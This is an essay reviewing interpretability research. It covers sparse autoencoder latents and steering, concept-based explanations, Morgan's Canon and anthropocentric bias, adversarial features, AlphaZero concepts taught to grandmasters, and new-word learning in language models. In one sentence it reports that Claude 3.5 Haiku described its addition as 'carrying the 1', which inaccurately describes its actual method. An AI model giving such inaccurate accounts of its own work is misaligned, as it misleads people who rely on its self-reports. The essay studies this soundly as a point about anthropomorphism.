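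A latent's activity can also mislead researchers about whether the model uses it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. One language consists of arithmetic expressions, and a model writing them must track how many parts are still missing. One sparse autoencoder latent was active exactly when one part was missing. If the model used this latent to count, forcing it to an extreme value should make the model stop too early or too late. But in four examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, the model wrote exactly that many, whatever value the researchers gave the latent. In a language that imitates simple English, changing the latent for adjectives had no visible effect on which parts of speech the model wrote.

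The model must keep count somewhere, since over 99% of the texts it writes are valid. The latent may be a by-product of the real counter or one of several copies, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

Menon and colleagues then changed the autoencoder's training to favour latents with predictable effects on the output. In the English-like language, the new latent for adjectives made nouns more likely, which is correct because only nouns can follow adjectives there. But the text became ungrammatical as soon as the effect was large. The method also found latents for only three parts of speech, and none in the other two languages. The researchers think it favours features whose effects are nearly linear, so training for causal effect may also bias which features are found.

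### Ninety autoencoders

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole autoencoders. The researchers trained 90, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. They gave each autoencoder a steering score and an automated interpretability score averaged over 100 latents.

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards the concept in the latent's description. A judge model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

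The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of autoencoders and asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Across all 90 autoencoders, tau was 0.30, which means the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

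The result depended heavily on sparsity:

| Latents active per token (approximate) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. Still, 0.54 is a substantial correlation and the study's best evidence that legibility and causal role can be related. The correlation may arise because, when only 50 latents are active, each has to account for more of the activation.

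The researchers suspected that many latents hardly steer the model and obscure the relationship between interpretability and steering. So they amplified each latent after the neutral opening "From my experience," and kept those that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This selection more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 in the smallest. They report that steering scores no longer correlated with interpretability among the selected latents (tau = −0.07).

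That second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain in steering rather than with the steering score. Suppose the selection raises one autoencoder's score from 0.10 to 0.25, and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable autoencoder steers better both before and after, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 150%, so the pair counts as a disagreement. The interpretability score also came from the original sample of latents, not the selected ones. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an autoencoder benefits from the selection, but it doesn't show whether the strongest latents are less legible than the rest.

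*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in interpretability scores like these to how researchers set up the scoring, so another setup might have ranked the 90 autoencoders differently.

Steering is also only one measure of causal role. It gives high scores to latents that make a model write about a concept, but a latent can matter in other ways. A latent for the word "not" might reverse the answers to many questions without making the model write "not" more often. It would fail a steering test, but switching it off would make many of those answers wrong. Steering also pushes latents well beyond their usual strength, so the results may differ from their effects on ordinary text.

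### What switches a feature on and what the feature does

Automated scores measure what activates a feature, while steering measures what the feature does to the output. A description can be right about one and wrong about the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated the two in the Gemma 2 models. For each latent, they calculated which 20 tokens its direction would favour if it fed straight into the model's output. They then computed two scores:

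- The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list.
- The output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model favour a token from the list as its next word.

One latent from layer 8 had "primary" and its variants at the top of its list. Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent from layer 22 had "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair.

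Most latents did not score high on both input and output. Latents in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, those in the last third typically had high output scores, and those in between tended to score low on both. This makes sense if early layers represent what the text says and late layers determine the next word. The "primary" latent has an understandable effect, since "school" often follows "primary". It fails the steering test only because the test checks whether the model writes the word in the label.

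Arad and colleagues used the output score to filter out latents that don't steer the model. They report steering scores two to three times those of an earlier study, but their scores were already higher than that study's without the filter. In the two layers they tested, the filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 and from 0.39 to 0.47. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the earlier study.

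Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a latent that makes a model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. An automated score based on those texts would underrate the latent. They found a slight negative correlation between scores for how easily a latent's activating texts can be described and a score for how easily its effect can be described. Some features that look illegible from the texts that activate them may therefore be legible from their effect on what the model writes.

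*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes features both by the texts that activate them and by their effects on the model's output. One feature is active on texts about competition in business and promotes words about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In general, descriptions based on activating texts better predicted what activates a feature, and descriptions based on output better predicted its effects. Combining them usually worked best on both tests.

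The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions matched for 41 latents. For 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the other, and for 13 they had no clear relation. So even for these well-described latents, the usual label often leaves out part of what the latent does.

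Descriptions of effects are also limited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods can express a feature only through words in the model's vocabulary, so they may fail on a feature that tracks, for example, a word's position in the text.

A latent's activity can be a poor guide to its effect even when researchers don't choose it for legibility. They also choose latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents with the highest scores is not the best way to steer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point about switching latents off, where a stronger correlation need not mean a larger effect. Legible features may do poorly in these tests mainly because people identify them by their activity.

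### Features that do what their labels say

Some named features have the effect their names suggest. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and its answers shifted towards the bridge. The "Texas" feature in the question about Dallas is stronger evidence of a causal role, because the model used it as a step towards an answer rather than just mentioning Texas.

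Researchers choose such demonstrations because they work, so we can't use them to estimate how common these features are. Arad and colleagues' random sample gives a rough estimate: about 60% of the latents had output scores below 0.01, which leaves about 40% with at least a slight effect in the expected direction. That share is far too large to dismiss the successes as flukes, but we still can't assume that a label describes an effect without testing it.

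### Rewriting a vision model in concepts

A handful of named features may not add up to the model's decision, even if each has a real effect. Concept-based explanations of image classifiers depend on the features adding up. They express a layer's activations in terms of a few concepts, such as "wheel" or "window", and give each concept a weight for each class. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether a reader could recover the model's output from such an explanation by multiplying each concept's strength by its weight and adding the results.

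Kumar and Ahuja first tested the existing measures of faithfulness on two explanations, a perfect one built from the model's own final weights and a worthless one built from random numbers. Under one earlier measure, the perfect explanation reproduced the model's top answer for 9% of images, and the random one for 98%. That measure trains a small network to translate concepts back into activations, and the network can learn to produce the right answer itself, as an overly flexible alignment map can. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, a simple sum, ranked the perfect explanation above the random one.

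They then compared seven methods, each with five concepts per class. On a task with about a hundred kinds of object, the best method was a sparse autoencoder. It chose the same top class as the model 99% of the time, but on average it assigned about 20% of the probability to the wrong classes. Another method agreed on the top class even more often but misplaced 38% of the probability. So an explanation can match the model's top class and still misrepresent its probabilities. When the task was to guess people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's explanation differed from the model by 3.7 years on average, and the only other method they could test differed by 32.6 years.

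Legibility is only partly to blame for these errors. Most of the methods look for each class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts fit other images badly. Kumar and Ahuja also studied only the final layer and didn't measure how well people understood the concepts. But three of the methods fully account for the model's scores only by including a remainder that no concept describes and that readers of the explanation never see.

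Adding concepts to remedy this can make the list too long for a person to follow easily, and it helped less than one might expect. Four of the methods barely improved or got worse, the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, and the two that improved steadily soon levelled off.

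## What does the study of animal minds say about judging by human standards?

Psychologists who study animals often find two explanations that fit the same behaviour, one of which makes the animal seem more like a person. They have argued for over a century about whether this resemblance should count for or against an explanation. In an early case, Conwy Lloyd Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had first done this by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, but an onlooker might have thought that it understood the latch.

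### Morgan's Canon

Morgan was a founder of comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ between species. In 1894 he proposed a rule, later called Morgan's Canon, that researchers may not attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if they can attribute it to one that is lower "in the psychological scale". Trial and error is lower than reasoning, so someone who follows the Canon won't credit the dog with reasoning about the latch.

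In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick describes several ways people have read the rule. Some behaviourists in the early twentieth century treated it as a ban on explaining animal behaviour by thoughts or feelings. Many later researchers accept the lower explanation by default whenever both fit the data. Others do not accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one, but leave the question open until then. Fitzpatrick thinks none of these policies is justified.

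The usual argument for the Canon is that people are prone to anthropomorphism, meaning they attribute human qualities to things without good grounds. In a 1944 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing one another. Fitzpatrick replies that defaulting to the lower explanation goes too far, because researchers can stay neutral when their evidence doesn't settle the matter. The default also makes researchers more likely to miss an ability the animal has.

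Another argument for preferring lower explanations is that they are simpler, but an explanation can be simple in one way and complicated in another. If chimpanzees and humans behave alike, they may have inherited one sophisticated ability from a common ancestor, or each may have evolved its own mechanism. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that the first explanation requires fewer evolutionary changes, even though it credits chimpanzees with the higher faculty.

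Morgan himself didn't think simplicity was a reliable sign of truth. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he observed that explanations often seem simple because they mistakenly appeal to familiar human traits. The simplest explanation would have been that the dog worked the latch as a person would. The same warning applies to legible explanations of networks.

A third argument is that simple kinds of learning are widespread in the animal kingdom, which makes them more probable before anyone looks at the evidence. This is reasonable for some species, such as fruit flies, which have tiny brains and probably can't reflect on their own thoughts. But a rule for all species ignores the differences between them. The argument can also become circular. If researchers assume simple learning whenever the evidence is unclear, it will look widespread partly because they assumed it.

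Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) argue in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* that philosophers have underrated Morgan's own reasoning. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If so, behaviour that the lower faculty can produce would not be evidence of such an advantage. This argument depends on how evolution works, so it doesn't automatically apply to neural networks.

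The Canon can also discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that the dance language might have remained unknown if von Frisch had accepted this explanation at the start. He would replace the Canon with Evidentialism, the principle that researchers should accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether those are higher or lower. Sober had made the same point about bias, writing that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". However, if two explanations pass the same tests, a researcher who follows Evidentialism accepts neither.

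### Two readings of the same chimpanzees

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to recognise human-like qualities in animals, the opposite of anthropomorphism. Smits objects in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence* that de Waal replaces one dogma with another. A long dispute over chimpanzees shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is making the mistake of anthropomorphism or of anthropodenial.

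In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other. In some trials the subordinate had a small head start, so it had to choose before its rival entered and couldn't base its choice on where the rival was going. It still tended to go for the piece that only it could see.

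The subordinate may have known what the dominant could see, or it may have followed a rule about behaviour, such as "avoid food that a dominant has faced", with no idea of seeing. Both explanations predict the same choice. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call favour the first because it explains many experiments at once, whereas the second seems to need a new rule for each result. Sober, in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, uses the statistical theory of model selection to explain why such unity is a virtue. A model with an adjustable rule for every past result can fit all of them and still predict new ones badly.

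In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner doubts that more experiments alone could settle whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others, because the two sides mean different things by the term. Both sides agree that chimpanzees often respond correctly to what others can see when competing with them, but mostly fail at cooperative tasks, such as choosing a person who can see them to beg from. Supporters count success in competition as a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli require an ability that works across very different situations, so they conclude from the same results that chimpanzees have no theory of mind.

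Buckner's main objection is that people rarely meet this standard either. Povinelli himself concedes that people don't use such abstract reasoning in most everyday dealings with others. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human thought. The word combines "anthropocentrism", the habit of treating humans as the standard, with "confabulation", because people sincerely misremember and overrate their own reasoning.

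Following the philosopher David Hume, he proposes setting the standard at what children and ordinary adults typically do, and testing both species under comparable conditions. In many experiments, the conditions were not comparable. Children often had a parent nearby and dealt with members of their own species, while captive chimpanzees had to deal with humans. In one well-known study by Povinelli, chimpanzees failed several tasks. Other chimpanzees later passed some of these tasks, possibly because they had more experience working with people.

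Anthropofabulation is just as easy with networks. People who find that a language model adds in an unfamiliar way may compare its method with column addition on paper. But many people would add 36 and 59 in their heads by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, which is also a shortcut.

### Auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism

Buckner has since applied the idea to machines. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that critics closely examine the performance of artificial systems but seldom the human performance they compare it with. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* finds this bias in four common complaints about deep networks: that they need too much data, break easily, are inscrutable, and exploit loopholes instead of learning real solutions.

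In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) begin by distinguishing performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is whether it could do the task under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models watch for good performance without competence but neglect cases where a competent system performs badly.

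They call this neglect auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability when something else, such as an extra demand in the test, may have caused it. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank examined whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. They asked models which sentence was better, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often revealed more knowledge, presumably because answering the question also required an explicit judgement.

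Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. One comparison tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people did better, but only they had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe one that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needs larger jars for glow sticks because something is too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another, as when memorised answers in Nanda and colleagues' network masked a general method the network had already learned.

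Mechanistic chauvinism is denying that a model has real competence at a task because its method isn't the human one, even while accepting that it matches or exceeds people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence should be judged by how general the method is. A procedure that works for all numbers counts as competence at addition, even if no person has ever added that way, whereas a table of memorised sums doesn't, because it is useless for any sum outside the table.

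Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining carefully designed behavioural experiments with studies of the mechanism, and using each to correct the other. Feucht and colleagues' work on months shows why this helps. If researchers had looked only at Llama's wrong answers, it would have seemed unable to do sums that it had usually done correctly. Researchers may use a human ability as a template for their search, but they should not treat it as a requirement. After enough rounds, they may end up with categories that fit machines better than the human ones. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that interpretability researchers can find a recognisable feature or circuit that the network hardly uses, and so project human ways of thinking onto it.

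### Is it only an excuse?

Some critics suspect that talk of hidden competence excuses poor performance. The clearest dispute is over analogies between strings of letters. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models of the time did poorly without a tool such as code execution.

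Millière and Rathkopf think that the difficulty of counting could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. The critics are right that a claim of competence can't be refuted if its defenders can name a new hindrance after every failure, just as skeptics can always deny that chimpanzees understand seeing if they can add a new behaviour rule after every success. But the counting explanation can be tested. If it is right, help with counting alone should restore the models' performance, and the models should also fail at counting tasks that involve no analogy. Researchers could also look inside a model to check whether it has found the relation between the letters before the counting goes wrong.

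Tests designed for people can also make machines look better than they are. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, tests such as professional licensing exams may measure the intended ability in people but mislead when applied to systems with very different strengths, such as memorising and finding shortcuts. A high score may reflect those strengths instead.

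### Two errors in explaining a network

People choosing between explanations of a neural network can make two mistakes. They can read a human algorithm into the network, as someone who assumed that Llama moves around a circle of twelve months would have done, or they can dismiss a mechanism that works as "mere heuristics" because it is unfamiliar. Heyes, in *Simple minds*, describes a similar pair of errors in research on animals. "Association-blindness" is the failure to consider simple associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour, and "simple-mindedness" is the assumption that associative learning is a better explanation than any more cognitive one.

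Guarding against one error can lead to more of the other. Suppose researchers can't tell from the available tests which of 40 networks run a general algorithm and which run a collection of special rules, and that 20 do each. A researcher who always assumes special rules will be wrong about 20 networks, and one who always assumes an algorithm will be wrong about the other 20. If 30 of the 40 use special rules, the first researcher makes only 10 mistakes and the second makes 30. So a default can be sensible, but only for someone who knows roughly how common each kind of network is, and nobody knows this for large models.

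The research on addition shows both risks. Someone applying a version of Morgan's Canon to language models might have stopped at the "bag of heuristics", and someone determined to avoid that mistake might have accepted the clock too early.

Morgan's scale is also a poor guide to legibility, because it ranks explanations by sophistication. A crude rule such as "raise all answers between 150 and 180" and a sophisticated textbook algorithm are both easy to follow. A mechanism that nobody can describe could be either crude or sophisticated. A researcher could therefore follow the Canon strictly and still choose only familiar explanations.

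One response is to let researchers with opposite biases compete. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology as a whole benefits when individual researchers follow the principle that suits their hunches, since others will follow the opposite one. ("Anthropectomy" means wrongly denying that animals have human-like qualities.) Something similar happened when rival groups explained the card-shuffling networks. But competition won't correct for a preference that all the rivals share, such as a preference for familiar mathematics.

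A more direct method is to study mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Taylor and colleagues propose that researchers look for an animal's "signatures", which include its errors, limits and biases, instead of asking only whether it passes a test. Fewer mechanisms can produce the same pattern of failure than can produce the same success. Zhong and colleagues used this approach to tell the "pizza" algorithm from the "clock" algorithm in neural networks. Researchers can use it without deciding whether the better explanation should be the more human one.

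### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers have much better access to the mechanism in networks than in animals, where they have to rely largely on behaviour, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. If a network competed for food as Hare's chimpanzees did, experimenters could search for a variable that represents what the rival can see and change only that. They could also repeat the test thousands of times on identical copies with no memory of earlier trials. Neutrality therefore has fewer drawbacks with networks than with animals, because researchers can usually get more evidence. More evidence doesn't guarantee a single answer, as the small XOR networks show.

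Networks also have no ancestors in common with people, so Sober's argument that a shared ability may be the more economical explanation for chimpanzees doesn't apply to them. Similar problems may still lead to similar solutions. Western scrub jays remember what food they have hidden, where and when, and don't look for worms that will have gone off. Cuttlefish seem to keep track of their meals in a similar way, although their lineage separated from that of birds over 550 million years ago. But similar solutions can differ in how they work. Bats, birds and insects all fly, with wings made of different parts. A shared task is therefore better evidence that a network has a similar ability than that it uses a similar mechanism.

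The third difference favours human standards. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which gives researchers a reason to expect human concepts in them that has no equivalent in research on wild animals. That reason doesn't extend to networks that learn from other material, such as protein structures or lists of moves in a game. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are the natural place to start but shouldn't limit what researchers may find. Training on human text also makes anthropomorphism harder to avoid, because a model can learn to describe its work as a person would, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it wrote that it had carried the 1.

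## Do networks use distinctions for which people have no concept?

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and plays better than any person. It never saw a human game or any human text, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. But saying that people have no concept for something can mean three different things:

- The concept is unfamiliar, but people can learn it. Russian treats light blue and dark blue as two separate colours, and English speakers can learn to do the same.
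- People can describe the concept only at great length, as if the sole description of a class of pictures were a list of all the pictures in it.
- Nobody could grasp the concept, however good the explanation.

Networks can use distinctions that can be described only by listing every case. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the classifiers memorised the labels. Such a distinction is hardly a concept, because it is useless for new pictures. We don't yet know whether networks that generalise well also depend on distinctions with no short description. There is some evidence that networks use unfamiliar concepts that people can learn. Nobody has found a concept beyond human grasp, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism remains unproven.

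### Patterns that look like noise

The best-known early evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the changes alter real patterns that predict the right label but that people don't see. Many researchers had regarded the mistakes as flaws in the classifiers.

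A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and non-robust if small changes to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. Suppose that a faint texture averages 0.2 on dogs and −0.2 on cats, that the shape of the ears averages 1 and −1, and that a change too small to notice can shift either score by 0.3. An adversary can push the texture's average to −0.1 on dogs and 0.1 on cats, so that it points to the wrong animal. The ears still average at least 0.7 on dogs. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features.

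To test whether non-robust features are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They took a picture of, for example, a dog, and changed it slightly so that an ordinary classifier saw a cat.
2. They labelled the changed picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new classifier on the result.
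4. They tested the new classifier on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with the same wrong label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most striking because a classifier that relies on visible features will call real dogs cats if every dog in its training set has the label "cat". These classifiers were right far more often than chance, so they must have learned the invisible patterns and found them again in ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of those models can be both meaningful to people and faithful.

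Later work has qualified this. Gabriel Goh found that when the labels are random, a little of the accuracy can come from visible features that leak into the changed pictures, although this doesn't explain the last row. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as without labels, so they may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

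Some of the patterns may also be more familiar than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, the network has a familiar concept and is just unusually sensitive to tiny changes in the image.

The relabelling experiment is still good evidence that networks use patterns people don't notice. But people can understand patterns they can't see. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that are invisible to us, and a special camera and a short explanation are enough to teach someone about them.

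### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero turned out to share many human chess concepts. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could read many of them from its activations, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that it does not share with people:

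1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then searched for a direction in its activations that scored at least as high at every step of the preferred continuation.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the direction and checked whether it then found the right moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
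4. They kept a direction only if the activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than those from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of the rest.

They then tested whether people could learn the remaining concepts. The students were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

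| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because gains and losses like these imply at least 0.3 if we calculate it across the concepts. The improvement is still probably not luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

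It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted them to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers controlled for such an effect when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero. They trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They had no such comparison group for the grandmasters.

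One of the concepts combined two ideas that strong players already know, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, in a way that was new. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off. Without the advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards.

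Schut and colleagues needed several sentences to describe this concept and suspect that they missed part of it. The players learned only from examples, with no description, so a person can apparently learn a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words.

The fourth step only compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games, so it doesn't prove that a concept is new to people. Grandmasters may know an idea but seldom get the chance to use it. The players' comments, such as "something new" and "not natural", are better evidence of novelty. The study also provides little evidence about concepts that people can't learn. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently did not learn, and suggests that more examples might have helped. It also reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes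 and then chose another.

### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). In it, they argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that people need new words for the machines' concepts. They accept that existing language may be able to describe any such concept, but the description could be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" could still talk about houses, but would have to explain the idea every time and could not form a word like "houseboat". Their argument therefore concerns concepts that take too long to describe, and doesn't depend on there being any that people can't grasp.

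They also hope new words will reduce bias. Researchers who label a unit "sentiment" tend to assume it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new label would remind them that they still have to find out what the unit represents.

To give a language model a new word, they add it to the model's vocabulary and train only the vector that stands for it. Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to a model. In one, they asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, and it nearly always said 5 or 7. A hundred of its guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, whereas ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

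In the third experiment, the researchers instead trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly, to learn what the model considers good. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, and refused to answer when asked for one that was extremely "not good". It rated the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2, a modest difference. The researchers could also describe both kinds in ordinary English, so this experiment didn't uncover a concept that needs a new word.

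In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain the new words. They had trained one word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer." to ordinary questions shortened Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median answer from Gemini, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4.

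Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The concept behind it, brevity, is familiar to people, and only its connection to the word "lack" is strange to them.

They tested descriptions by putting them into a prompt in place of the new word. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Longer descriptions, which another model wrote from Gemma's explanations, closed 83%. But one of the concepts was to use the word "like" a lot. For that concept, the new word closed the whole gap and the description closed only 32%, even though a person could describe the concept in a few words. So a short description may exist even when a model fails to describe a concept.

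Another experiment involved answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a given reference answer. This concept is easy to define, but few people could recognise such answers by reading them. After training on a new word for the concept, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when given only five examples in the prompt. So a person may be unable to use a concept even with a short, exact definition.

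### Finding a concept before understanding it

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search for concepts that doesn't begin with human ones. It uses the term "xeno-representations", from the Greek word for "foreign", for distinctions that a language model represents and uses but that people can't adequately relate to concepts they already have.

Their proposal relies on the difference between identifying a representation and saying what it means. Researchers may know where a representation is, which inputs activate it and what happens when they change it, and still not know what it represents. Bricken and colleagues were briefly in this position when the base64 latent seemed to follow no rule.

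Pierucci and colleagues suggest three tests for a candidate:

1. Researchers can find it reliably across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour in a specific way, unlike changes of similar size in random directions.
3. Attempts to describe it give poor or inconsistent results, while its structure and effects remain stable.

They also recommend looking for candidates in one set of data and testing them in another, so that researchers aren't misled by a candidate that did well by chance. The first two tests would be useful for any feature, including those with familiar labels. The third is much weaker, because the result depends on who is trying to describe the candidate. The base64 latent and the concept of using "like" a lot might both have passed it for a while. If a candidate passes all three tests, nobody has described it yet. To show that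 people can't grasp it, researchers would at least have to try teaching it, as Schut and colleagues did.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that current methods find mostly familiar concepts because researchers look mainly for those. Many methods need human-labelled examples or start from a trait that someone can name. Even methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, usually count as successful only if people can label the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life, and answer that we may be looking in the wrong places.

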